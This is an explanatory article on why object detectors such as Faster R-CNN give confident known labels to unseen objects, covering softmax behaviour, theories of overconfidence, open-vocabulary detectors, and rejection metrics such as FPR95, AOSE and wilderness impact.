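# Confident mislabelling of unseen objects by object detectors, and the FPR95 measure of unknown-object rejection

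## Object detectors, confidence scores and objects they were not trained on

An object detector is a computer program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a photograph and returns a set of rectangles, each with a category name and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers fix the list of categories before training. A detector in use will eventually process a photograph of an object whose category is not on the list, and it often gives that object a listed name with a high confidence score.

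*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on training detectors to reject unknown objects, illustrates the problem with a moose. The detector had learned ten labels from driving images: pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light and traffic sign. Given a picture of a moose, it drew a box around the animal and assigned one of these labels with high confidence. None of the ten labels is correct for a moose, so a faultless detector would have returned nothing for it.

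A known class is a category on the training list, and a known object is one that belongs to a known class. Any other object is an unseen object. Papers also call unseen objects "unknown" or "out-of-distribution" (OOD), and known objects "in-distribution" (ID). A detection consists of a rectangle, its label and a number called its confidence.

Other detectors make the same mistake with other animals. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (2020), show a picture of an elephant in which one detector reported a cow with 0.96 confidence and a horse with 0.93. The problem has persisted through several generations of detectors. In *SAM3-O2D2*, Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026) still describe detectors as prone to overconfidence on unseen objects, and in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and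 Kang (2026) show a giraffe that a detector labelled as a horse with 0.96 confidence.

### One image through Faster R-CNN

The moose, the cow and both horses came from the same detector design, *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). It works in two stages, first proposing regions that may hold an object and then classifying each region. The design is old for the field, but much of the research on unseen objects still uses it.

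Suppose the moose photograph measures 1000 by 600 pixels. A stack of convolutional layers, called the backbone, turns it into a feature map, which is a coarse grid of about 60 by 40 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers describing the surrounding patch of the image. A small network, the region proposal network, slides over the grid and starts from nine reference boxes at every cell, in three sizes and three shapes, or roughly 20,000 boxes for the whole picture. For each box it outputs a correction to the position and size, and an "objectness" score. During training, a reference box counts as an object only if it overlaps closely enough with something the annotators labelled, so the score estimates whether the box contains a member of any known class, rather than an object of any kind. The moose can get a label only if at least one region on it has a high enough objectness score.

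Many of the proposed regions cover nearly the same spot, so the detector removes overlapping ones. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover together. Two 10 by 10 squares, one shifted sideways by 5, share 50 units of area and cover 150, so their IoU is one third. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1. A procedure called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. With a limit of 0.7, Ren and colleagues were left with about 2,000 regions per image and passed the best 300 to the second stage.

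That second stage comes from an earlier detector, *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). The stage divides the part of the feature map inside a region into a grid of fixed size, such as 7 by 7, and keeps the largest value in each cell. Further layers turn these values into a feature vector, a list of numbers that has the same length for a distant traffic light as for a moose that fills the frame. A last layer uses this vector to compute one raw number, called a logit, for each known class and one for a catch-all background class. The driving detector therefore produces eleven logits per region.

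Logits can take any value. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. If f_k is the logit of class k, K is the number of known classes and background has the index 0, then

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_0) + exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)).

Take an invented detector with only three entries, background, car and pedestrian, whose logits for the moose region are 1, 2 and 5. The exponentials are about 2.7, 7.4 and 148.4, and the softmax outputs are 0.017, 0.047 and 0.936. The detector reports a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.936. (Why training lets the logit of a wrong label run so far ahead is a separate question.)

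A detector that was not trained on moose may fail to label one as background, because it learned the background class from a limited range of examples. Girshick drew a quarter of the training regions from proposals with an IoU of at least 0.5 with a labelled object, and gave them that object's class. The rest were background examples, drawn from proposals whose highest IoU with any labelled object was between 0.1 and 0.5. Much of what the detector learned as background was therefore the surroundings and partial views of known objects. For one dataset, Ren and colleagues lowered the 0.1 threshold to zero, which let in regions that touch no labelled object. But no choice of training regions can include an example of everything the detector may later be shown.

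The detector now has several hundred regions with probabilities, most of them low. It discards every box whose confidence falls below a detection threshold. Ren and colleagues used 0.6 for the pictures in their paper. Lee and colleagues give thresholds of 0.5728 for a widely used Faster R-CNN model trained on everyday photographs and 0.4006 for another trained on driving images. Each threshold was chosen using validation images from the dataset its model was trained on, so performance on unseen objects did not affect the choice.

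With a threshold below 0.5, a detector can report an object even when it assigns a higher probability to background. Dhamija and colleagues point out that detectors of this kind consider each known class's probability separately, without checking whether background has the highest probability. For example, the driving model's threshold allows a region with 0.55 on background and 0.41 on pedestrian to be labelled a pedestrian. This cannot happen under the other model's threshold, because a probability above 0.5 is always the largest.

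The last step is another round of non-maximum suppression, which Girshick runs separately for each class. A cow box can eliminate other cow boxes but not a horse box, so one animal may keep two boxes with different labels. The cow at 0.96 and the horse at 0.93 in the elephant picture must come from two different regions, because the scores from a single softmax sum to 1.

YOLO detectors skip the separate proposal stage and pass each class logit f through its own sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−f)). The class scores therefore need not sum to one, and a region with nothing of interest should get a low score for every class. Some versions add an objectness score, which Dhamija and colleagues found to be high on many unseen objects too. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (2023) introduced RT-DETR, which starts from a set of "object queries" that a decoder refines step by step into boxes with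 confidences. RT-DETR needs no non-maximum suppression.

### Which objects count as unseen

An object is unseen if its class is not on the list of classes the detector was trained on, so the same object can be unseen for one detector and not for another. Most of the class lists and test images in this field come from four collections of labelled photographs.

- PASCAL VOC has 20 everyday categories, among them person, car, bottle, sofa, cat, cow and horse. The version that Du and colleagues used has 16,551 training images.
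- COCO (Common Objects in Context) has 80 categories, which include all 20 of VOC's.
- OpenImages has a much finer vocabulary, with labels such as human nose, houseplant, jaguar and zucchini.
- BDD100K, from the Berkeley DeepDrive project, consists of driving scenes with the ten labels listed above. Du and colleagues trained on 69,853 of its images.

A zebra is a known object for a detector trained on COCO but an unseen one for a detector trained on VOC. The same is true of objects in all 60 COCO categories that VOC lacks, so COCO is a convenient source of test pictures for VOC detectors, provided that testers first remove any that also contain people, chairs or other VOC objects.

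The word "unseen" is slightly misleading. A moose may well appear in the corner of a training photograph, but it still counts as unseen if no annotator labelled it. The term does not cover new views of known objects, in snow or rain for example. Dhamija and colleagues put these in a separate category, though they also lead to wrong labels. Some false boxes contain no object at all. Another of their pictures has a box labelled "train", with a confidence of 0.86, on what they describe as simple background.

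### What mean average precision measures

Researchers usually grade detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which is the mean of the average precision for each class. To calculate average precision for the class horse, they sort all horse detections in the test set from most to least confident. A detection is correct if its IoU with a labelled horse reaches a set threshold and no earlier detection was matched to that horse. At each point in the list, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled horses found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

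VOC's rule calculates mAP at a single IoU threshold of 0.5. COCO's rule averages it over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which lowers the score much more for loosely drawn boxes. One of Ren and colleagues' models scored 42.7 percent on COCO images by VOC's rule and 21.9 percent by COCO's, so scores from the two rules are not comparable. A paper on unseen objects that reports an mAP of 48 or 49 on PASCAL VOC is normally using COCO's rule.

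Detectors have improved a great deal on COCO. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* reports a score of 53.1 for a mid-sized RT-DETR, and *RT-DETRv4* (2025) reports 57.0 for its largest model. Both scores cover only COCO's 80 categories.

Average precision does not show what a detector mistook for a known object. Suppose a test set contains two horses, and a detector returns three horse detections: a correct one at 0.95 confidence, a false one at 0.90 and a correct one at 0.60. Precision is 1 when the detector has found the first horse and two thirds when it has found the second, so average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. The result is the same whether the false detection is a giraffe or a patch of hedge.

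mAP penalises a known label on an unseen object, as Dhamija and colleagues acknowledge, but it counts that error together with boxes on random texture. The size of the penalty also depends on how many unseen objects are in the test photographs, and a collection assembled around 20 categories may not contain many. Dhamija and colleagues conclude that the VOC and COCO protocols overestimate how well detectors perform in the real world. This seems right, though the size of the overestimate will vary with where the detector is used.

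Du and colleagues took one detector, with an mAP of 48.7 on PASCAL VOC, and added various methods for rejecting unseen objects. They scored each method by FPR95, the share of detections on unknown-object images that still pass when the method keeps 95 percent of detections on known-object images. With COCO photographs as the unknown images, one method let through 56.89 percent and another 96.46 percent. Both systems have the same mAP, because the methods only attach an extra score to detections that the detector has already made, so mAP gives no basis for choosing between them.

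### Mislabelled and ignored objects

A detector can fail on an unseen object by giving it a box with a known label and a confidence above the detection threshold, as with the moose, or by giving it no such box. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) count an unseen object as mislabelled if a box with a known label has an IoU of at least 0.5 with it, and as ignored if no box reaches that overlap. One of their pictures shows camels that the detector missed, along with a mistaken detection of a car.

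Detectors often ignore unseen objects. Montoya and colleagues took the Faster R-CNN models released by Du and colleagues and ran them on the test images meant to contain only unseen objects. The VOC model returned no detections on 27 percent of the OpenImages pictures and 36 percent of the COCO pictures. For the driving model, the shares were 59 and 45 percent. Because these are shares of images, they leave out unseen objects that the detector missed in pictures where it boxed something else.

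The detection threshold determines which unseen objects the detector mislabels and which it ignores. If an engineer raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.7, the detector will ignore a moose that it had labelled a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.6, but it will also miss some real pedestrians. Methods that reject unseen objects usually run after this step, so they can only reject boxes that scored above the threshold.

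Whether a detector is at fault for ignoring an unknown object depends on what it is used for. Dhamija and colleagues describe a detector's aim as finding the objects on its list and neglecting everything else. By that standard, ignoring a moose is a success, and it clearly is one for a camera that counts buses at a depot. Montoya and colleagues, who have driving and medical imaging in mind, argue that overlooking an unknown object can be as hazardous as misclassifying it. Overlooking may even be worse in a car whose planning software relies on the detector to find obstacles, since the car can still brake for a moose labelled as a pedestrian. A wrong label does more harm where the software uses it to predict movement, or where a person acts on the label alone.

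## Why an unseen object can receive a known label with high confidence

Researchers have several explanations for why a detector labels a moose as a pedestrian, or a giraffe as a horse, with high confidence. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture and usually have no background class. Detectors usually have a background class or some equivalent, so an explanation that works for a classifier may be incomplete for a detector.

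### A fixed list of labels

According to *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017), a network trained on a closed list of classes must assign any picture to one of them. Softmax gives the entries on the list scores that add up to 1. If a detector with three known classes computes logits of 6, 2 and 1 for a region, and 1 for background, the first class gets a score of 0.97.

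Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between the logits. If every logit were lower by 5, the first class would still get 0.97, although its logit would fall from 6 to 1. Confidence therefore measures how far one label is ahead of the others on the list. For a region that contains a giraffe, "horse" can easily be well ahead of "car" and "bottle".

This only partly explains the error in a detector. A fixed list does not produce high confidence by itself, since equal logits would give each of the four entries only 0.25. A detector can also decline to name an object, because its list includes background. In the example, a background logit of 8 would give background 0.88 and the first class 0.12. A full explanation must therefore include why the background logit stays low for a moose.

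Detectors that use a separate sigmoid for each class also mislabel unseen objects with high confidence, even though they do not divide a fixed total among the classes. This suggests that dividing a fixed total is not the main cause of the error. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) cites Dhamija and colleagues' finding that confident mislabelling occurs despite a background class, and despite separate yes-or-no classifiers for each class.

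Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, tried the obvious remedy on image classifiers, which is to reject every output below some softmax probability. They found that this helped somewhat but did not solve the problem of "fooling images", which get confident labels although people cannot recognise anything in them.

### What training leaves unconstrained

The usual training loss for a region is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If the three other entries have a logit of 0, the correct label needs a logit of 3.3 to reach a probability of 0.9, and 5.7 to reach 0.99. The loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010 between those two points. It never reaches zero, so widening the gap between the correct label's logit and the others always reduces it further, which is why the logits of trained networks are often far apart.

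The loss depends only on the detector's outputs for regions used in training. If none of those regions contains a moose, the detector can give a moose any logits without increasing the loss.

Du and colleagues illustrate this with a three-way softmax classifier trained on points in a plane. The points came from three Gaussian distributions and formed three clouds, each representing a known class. The classifier gave high confidence even in regions far from all three clouds. The training points only determine how it must behave near the clouds, and it extends the same division of the plane into the empty areas. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, attributes the overconfidence to a decision boundary that "is not conservative".

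The illustration has no background class, but a detector also trains on background regions. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) uses "known unknowns" for classes that a network has been trained to reject, and a moose that never appeared in the training images is not one of them.

An experiment by Du and colleagues suggests that background regions are poor substitutes for unseen objects. They trained VOC detectors to separate known objects from background regions, which stood in for unknown objects. They then measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen known detection scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 50 percent. On COCO photographs, AUROC was 63.45 percent when they used all background regions and 77.26 percent when they used only those with a high background probability. Both results were worse than the 83.69 percent that an ordinary detector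 reached with the energy score, which combines its logits into one number. Du and colleagues suggest that background regions are too similar to known objects, which is plausible because many of them show part of one.

Training photographs also contain objects that nobody labelled. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a difficulty that image classification does not have. For example, a VOC photograph might show a dog next to a lamp. VOC has no lamp category, so if training samples a region around the lamp, that region counts as background, and the detector is penalised for labelling it a bottle. After training on enough such regions, the detector will tend to ignore lamps.

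Whether this happens depends partly on the sampling rule. Girshick's lower limit of 0.1 IoU would exclude from training a region around a lamp that stood well away from the dog, while Ren and colleagues' limit of zero would allow it.

Training a detector to treat lamps as background reduces the number of confident labels it gives to lamps. It does little to prevent confident labels on the moose, and it is a drawback for anyone who wants the detector to notice unfamiliar objects. It also complicates testing, because the moose is new to the detector but the lamp is something it has learned to ignore. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) criticises the test protocols of the time for mixing these two kinds of object.

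### Arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) must give high-confidence predictions for some inputs. A ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The four-step proof allows for convolutional, fully connected and residual layers and for pooling, which are also the main components of Faster R-CNN.

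1. For an input x, the list of all pixel values, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the logit of class k is a linear function of the input, v_k · x + a_k.
2. A network has finitely many ReLUs and so finitely many on-off patterns. These patterns divide the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions with flat sides.
3. Multiplying x by a growing number α moves the input along a straight ray from the origin. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and return to it, so the ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.
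4. In that final region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls further ahead of the others as α grows, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

Suppose v_k · x is 0.3 for one class and 0.1 for the other, and both constants are zero. The logits then differ by 0.2α, which gives a confidence of 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights in a region, and Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition.

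Softmax alone does not cause this high confidence. Hein and colleagues also prove that, far from the training data, a radial basis function network gives each of K classes a probability near 1/K. Its logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, so at that distance they are all close to zero, and softmax turns equal logits into equal probabilities.

The theorem leaves open which class wins. In a detector it could be background, and then the detector would correctly report nothing.

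A more serious problem is that an ordinary photograph of a moose is not "far" from the training data in the theorem's sense. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1 here, and scaling an image up soon takes it outside that range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They tested the effect by multiplying random noise by α until a network was 99.9 percent confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the median α was 8.1, which makes many pixels several times brighter than white. When they forced the values back into the valid range, 99.9 percent of the images still got a confidence above 95 percent. A similar effect can therefore occur with valid images, but these were harsh noise, whereas a photograph of a moose has much the same edges and textures as the training photographs.

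Hein and colleagues also trained networks to spread their probability evenly over all classes when given noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on ordinary noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes. On photographs of house numbers it fell from 0.800 to 0.263. But on CIFAR-100, which contains everyday photographs in a different set of categories, it was 0.764 both before and after. The training almost completely removed overconfidence on noise but did not reduce it on everyday photographs, the case most like the moose, which suggests that the two kinds of overconfidence have largely different causes.

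### Shared features and the familiarity hypothesis

An unseen object can share many features with a known one. The last layer of a classifier computes the logit of class k as a weighted sum, Σ_j w_kj z_j, where z_j is the activation of feature j and w_kj is its weight for that class. For example, three features might respond to hooves, long legs and a mane, each with a weight of 1 for "horse". A horse activates each of them at 2 and gets a "horse" logit of 6. A giraffe activates the first two at 2 and the mane feature at 1.5, and gets 5.5. The giraffe's very long neck doesn't change the sum if no feature responds to it. If the other classes have logits of 2, 1 and 1, softmax gives "horse" a confidence of 0.97 for the horse and 0.95 for the giraffe.

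In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) try to explain why a classifier's highest logit is a fairly good guide to whether an object is unseen, with lower values for unseen objects. They hypothesize that the logit falls mainly because familiar features are missing, not because the network has detected anything new. This also accounts for confident errors, because an unseen object with enough familiar features will get a high logit however strange the rest of it is.

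Some of the evidence comes from Dietterich and Guyer, who trained a network on six CIFAR-10 categories and held out the other four. Images of known classes had about ten features with an activation above 1, while images of unseen classes had about six. Other researchers had already found that feature vectors of unseen objects are shorter on average and, in several visualisations, lie closer to the centre than those of known objects. These findings fit poorly with any explanation based on extreme distance, including Du and colleagues' account of high-confidence regions far outside the clusters of known-object features.

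Dietterich and Guyer tested whether the missing features belong to the object or to its surroundings. They trained a classifier on eight VOC categories, with extra ImageNet images, and held out seven categories. They blurred the object in each known image and recorded which activations changed. They then compared the feature activations of the held-out image with the lowest maximum logit to the average for known images. Weaker activation of features that normally support the label accounted for 6.2 points of the drop in the logit. Another 1.1 points came from features that count against the label and normally have low activation when the object is present. All other features whose activation changed with blurring contributed less than 0.2 points.

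The same supporting features explained nearly all the variation across the 857 held-out images. In the images with the highest logits, these features contributed more than in an average known image. A rejection method would accept these high-logit images, so the result is directly relevant to confident errors.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

- Hiding a known object should make it look unseen. Blurring the known objects reduced AUROC from 67.1 to 54.0 percent, which is close to guessing.
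- Training on additional categories should help, because it produces more specialised features. Adding 80 categories to a network with ten known ones raised AUROC from 75.7 to 88.6 percent.
- The highest logit should work better than the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the average of the nearest known class and does not select the features relevant to that class. On CIFAR-10, the highest logit reached 88.3 percent and the Mahalanobis distance 59.7 percent.

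All of these experiments used image classifiers. Du and colleagues' results allow a rough test of the last prediction on detectors, if the energy score stands in for the highest logit. With COCO photographs as the unknown images, the VOC detector matched the prediction, with an AUROC of 83.69 percent for the energy score and 59.25 percent for the Mahalanobis distance. The order was reversed for the driving detector, with 77.48 percent for the energy score and 84.92 percent for the Mahalanobis distance. This does not refute the hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to assume that it holds equally well for every detector.

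Detectors have one advantage over classifiers in that they already score each detected object separately. Dietterich and Guyer recommend this because a familiar object elsewhere in the picture can stop a classifier from flagging an unseen one.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what happens to the information that would reveal an object as new. Dietterich and Guyer suspect that the network never extracts much of it. They compare this to an experiment in which kittens that had seen only vertical lines, or only horizontal ones, became almost blind to the other kind. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) similarly attributes missed anomalies to new features that the trained network does not capture well.

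Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, propose instead that the network picks up part of the information but loses it at the end. Their "attenuation hypothesis" is that small weights in the trained network shrink features that do little to tell the known classes apart, although these features could help to identify unknown ones. Their method uses the features both before and after this shrinking, and removing either set made it worse. If they are right, a detector may have a feature that responds to the giraffe's neck but give it almost no weight. The two accounts are compatible, since a network could miss some new features and discard others.

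The hypothesis also implies that unseen objects closely related to known classes should be the hardest to reject. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this pattern the "familiarity trap".

### Overconfidence and calibration

Testing a detector's calibration on known classes gives no assurance about its confidence on unseen ones. A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that about 90 percent of its detections with a confidence of 0.9 have the right label. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 such detections on photographs similar to its training data, and 900 are correct. If it also labels 100 giraffes, an unseen class, as horses with a confidence of 0.9, only 900 of 1,100 detections are correct, or about 82 percent, although the detector has not changed.

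Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides all logits by the same number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 6, 2, 1 and 1 from the earlier example become 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 0.97 to 0.77. But if a horse and a giraffe have the same logits, they get the same confidence at every temperature. Hein and colleagues say that calibration methods cannot be used to detect unseen data. Their theorem holds at any temperature because dividing by T only makes the gap grow more slowly.

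This may be slightly too pessimistic for ordinary photographs. Du and colleagues' comparison includes ODIN, which combines temperature scaling with a small change to the image. For the VOC detector, with COCO photographs as the unknown images, ODIN had an FPR95 of 59.82 percent, compared with 70.99 percent for unmodified softmax confidence. The change to the image may account for some of that improvement.

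### Open-vocabulary detectors

Open-vocabulary detectors can also give an unseen object a known label, even though users can type in the categories they want. These detectors rely on vision-language models, which learn from very large collections of images with text and turn both into vectors in the same space. The detector compares each region's vector with that of each category name and assigns the most similar name.

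The list of names is still finite, so in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) define an unknown object for these detectors as one that is missing from the list, even if the training data contained many examples of it. They tested seven detectors on 4,952 COCO images. They ran each detector on every image twice, first with all 80 COCO names and then without the names of the categories in that image, so that every detection in the second run was an error. For a picture of a giraffe and a person, the second list had 78 names, including "horse".

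The errors were hard to separate from correct detections. A threshold that kept 95 percent of the correct detections from the first run also accepted so many errors that only 5.9 to 21.9 percent of accepted detections were correct. Raising the threshold until 95 percent of accepted detections were correct removed more than half of the correct ones, even for the best detector.

This experiment suggests that the fixed list of names matters more than the earlier arguments implied. A model trained on data from across the internet has probably learned what a giraffe looks like, so a lack of training examples cannot fully explain why it calls one a horse. Six of the seven detectors also had some kind of background entry, but in five of those six it was a vector of zeros. Such a vector has zero similarity to every region, so any name with a positive similarity scores higher.

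The total number of errors is less informative. The detectors ViLD and OV-DETR each made 1,485,600 errors, exactly 300 per image, while Detic and CORA each made 495,200, exactly 100 per image. Miller and colleagues set no minimum score, so these totals probably reflect a limit on the number of boxes per image, and many of those boxes would have had very low scores.

Only 7.5 percent of ViLD's accepted detections were correct, compared with 21.9 percent of VLDet's, because ViLD made 13 times as many errors on unlisted objects before thresholding. The published figures imply that ViLD's 95 percent threshold accepted a smaller share of those errors, about 13 percent, compared with about 44 percent for VLDet.

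Miller and colleagues also compared these errors with confusions between listed categories, such as calling a dog a cat when both names are available. They report that confidence is less useful for detecting errors on unlisted objects. For ViLD, however, about 31 percent of the confusions between listed categories passed the same threshold, more than twice the share for errors on unlisted objects. The poorer result for unlisted objects seems to be due to their number, since ViLD made 11.7 times as many of these errors as confusions between listed categories.

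Miller and colleagues found that vision-language classifiers tend to be overconfident on unlisted objects, while the detectors more often gave low confidence to correct detections. Their pictures include confident errors from every detector, but these were not the main difficulty, and much of the overlap between the scores of known and unlisted objects came from known objects with low scores.

Adding more names to the list does not solve the problem. When Miller and colleagues added related nouns to an image classifier's list, the classifier became worse at both recognising listed objects and rejecting others. They also gave the detectors random strings, such as "braxl", or random vectors as alternatives to the listed names, and treated any region that matched one as unknown. This worked fairly well for OV-DETR. With 100 random strings, its errors fell from 1,485,600 to 239,118, while its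 mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell only from 43.0 to 40.1. For Detic, 100 random vectors removed every error but left just 371 of its 14,670 correct detections. Random strings made ViLD worse at separating errors from correct detections. Miller and colleagues could not find a property of the detectors that explained these differences. The seven detectors were published between 2021 and 2023, and newer ones may respond differently.

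## Counting unseen objects that detectors label as known

Detectors sometimes give an unseen object a known label, such as labelling a moose as a pedestrian. To measure how often this happens, researchers run a detector on a large set of images in which the unseen objects are marked, and count the boxes with known labels that overlap them.

### Absolute open-set error

*Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, by Dimity Miller and three colleagues, contains one of the earliest counts. They trained SSD, a one-stage detector from 2016 with a background class, on COCO's 80 categories and tested it on 30,000 computer-generated images of 1,000 indoor scenes. The scenes contain 182 kinds of object, 100 of which are not in COCO. The images come with an outline of every object, known or not, which photograph collections rarely provide.

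The team called its count the absolute open-set error (AOSE). Later papers usually describe AOSE as the number of unseen objects that receive a known label, but the original definition counts boxes that have a known label and an IoU below 0.5 with every known object. One unseen object can therefore cause several errors. In a photograph taken by the team's robot, SSD labelled a single drinks shelf as a refrigerator four times. Read literally, the definition also includes a box on a bare wall, or one drawn too loosely around a chair.

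At the setting that gave its best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, SSD made 18,331 of these errors, or about 0.6 per image. It found only 16.5 percent of the known objects, and only 32.8 percent of its detections were correct. Its performance on known objects was also poor, perhaps because rendered rooms look different from COCO's photographs.

The team then tried to reduce the errors with dropout sampling. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, and developers normally disable it afterwards. The team left it on and ran each image through the network up to 42 times, with different neurons missing each time. In one example, 42 passes produced 393 boxes, which the method sorted into 29 groups of almost identical boxes. It averages the softmax scores in each group and computes the entropy of the average,

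H = −Σ_k q_k log q_k,

where q_k is the average score of class k. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. The method rejects groups whose entropy is above a threshold.

Suppose every pass gives a box 0.9 for "refrigerator" and 0.1 for "oven". The entropy is then 0.33, using natural logarithms. If half of the passes give the reverse, the average scores are 0.5 each and the entropy is 0.69, although each pass is as confident as before. The threshold that the team used for the drinks-shelf photograph, 0.64, would accept the first box and reject the second. On that photograph, dropout sampling removed all the refrigerator detections and kept a correct detection of a person, whereas applying the same threshold to a single pass removed the person detection and kept two refrigerator detections.

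The effect of dropout sampling on the error count for the rendered images depended on the entropy threshold. With 42 passes and the threshold that gave the best F1 score, AOSE rose to 32,034, 75 percent more than for plain SSD. The F1 score also rose, from 0.220 to 0.309, because the detector found many more known objects. With a stricter threshold that brought the F1 score back to 0.220, AOSE was 9,256, about half that of plain SSD. With ten passes, AOSE at the same F1 score was slightly lower, at 8,225, and each image took about half a second instead of two.

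The same network with the same 42 passes can therefore have an AOSE of 9,256 or 32,034. The comparison at equal F1 scores is better evidence that dropout sampling helps, because a detector can reduce its AOSE just by reporting fewer objects, down to zero if it reports none.

### Adding photographs without known objects

Dhamija and colleagues moved the test to ordinary photographs. They trained detectors on VOC's 20 categories and tested them on a mix of images with and without objects from those categories. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (Fontanel, Tarantino and colleagues, 2022) describes one version, WR1, which combines the VOC 2007 test set with 4,952 COCO photographs that contain no VOC objects, for a total of nearly 10,000 images. A faultless detector would return nothing for the COCO photographs, so any drop in precision when they are added comes from detections on them.

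Dhamija and colleagues also examined RetinaNet, which has a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known class and no background class. Like Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, it does not reliably reject unseen objects. For example, it labelled one as a cow with 0.77 confidence. They argue that neither a background class nor separate classifiers limit "open-space risk", roughly the risk of assigning a known class to inputs far from any training example.

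Faster R-CNN does not discard every region where background has the highest probability, because background can score higher than the correct class even on known objects. Discarding all these regions would remove correct detections as well. The designers of such detectors accept some false detections to find more known objects.

### Wilderness impact

Dhamija and colleagues introduced a metric, which later papers call wilderness impact (WI), to measure how much unseen objects reduce precision. WI is the precision on known classes without unseen objects, divided by the precision with them, minus 1.

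Let T be the number of correct detections, U the number of false detections on unseen objects, and F the number of all other false detections. Precision is T/(T + F) without the unseen objects and T/(T + F + U) with them. Dividing the first by the second gives

WI = (T + F + U)/(T + F) − 1 = U/(T + F).

T cancels out only if it is the same in both tests. It is the same at equal recall, because recall is T divided by the number of labelled known objects, and the added photographs contain no such objects. WI is therefore the number of false detections on unseen objects divided by the number of all other detections with a known label.

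Suppose a detector makes 80 correct detections and 20 wrong ones, then 10 more on unseen objects. Its precision falls from 0.80 to 80/110, or about 0.727. Dividing 0.80 by 80/110 gives 1.10, so WI is 0.10. The short formula gives the same result, 10/100.

A weakness of the formula is that WI falls when a detector makes more errors unrelated to unseen objects. A second detector with 80 correct detections, 60 wrong ones and 10 on unseen objects has a WI of 10/140, or 0.07. It looks less affected by unseen objects than the first detector, although it makes as many errors on them and three times as many other errors. Researchers should therefore report mAP alongside WI, as they usually do.

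WI also depends on how many unseen objects the test contains. With twice as many similar COCO photographs, the first detector would make about 20 errors on them, and its WI would rise to about 0.20.

Papers also measure it at different confidence thresholds. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) uses the threshold at which a detector reaches a recall of 0.8. *OSAD* (2024), a paper on recognising aircraft in radar images, uses a threshold of 0.5 and multiplies the result by 100.

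### Counts on COCO-Open

Errors on unseen objects can be counted only if those objects are labelled. VOC and COCO have labels only for their own categories, so *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (2023) introduced two test sets with labelled unknown objects. One of them, COCO-Mixed, contains both known and unknown objects.

In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) found that many unseen objects in COCO-Mixed, such as traffic cones, had no label. They relabelled the images by hand, and a second annotator checked the result. They also removed ambiguous images, such as a picture of soup in which each piece of vegetable might count as an object. The new set, COCO-Open, has 890 images with 4,943 known objects and 1,853 unseen ones, compared with 433 labelled unseen objects in the 897 images of COCO-Mixed.

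Zhang and colleagues compared five methods based on Deformable DETR, which belongs to the same family as RT-DETR. Known objects are those in COCO's 80 categories. They also used LVIS, which has many more categories but incomplete labels. The table gives AOSE and WI, and lower is better for both.

| Method | AOSE, COCO-Mixed | AOSE, COCO-Open | WI, COCO-Open | AOSE, LVIS | WI, LVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
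| OW-DETR | 1,296 | 3,755 | 7.42 | 25,516 | 8.44 |
| CAT | 1,343 | 4,131 | 7.32 | 25,560 | 8.05 |
| PROB | 770 | 1,855 | 7.03 | 11,848 | 8.87 |
| HYP-OW | 326 | 881 | 5.96 | 6,348 | 9.73 |
| NAN-SPOT (random forest) | 104 | 308 | 4.88 | 4,640 | 9.36 |

The reported WI values must have been multiplied by 100. As a plain ratio, 4.88 would mean almost five errors on unseen objects for each of the other detections, which would require far more than the total of 308 errors.

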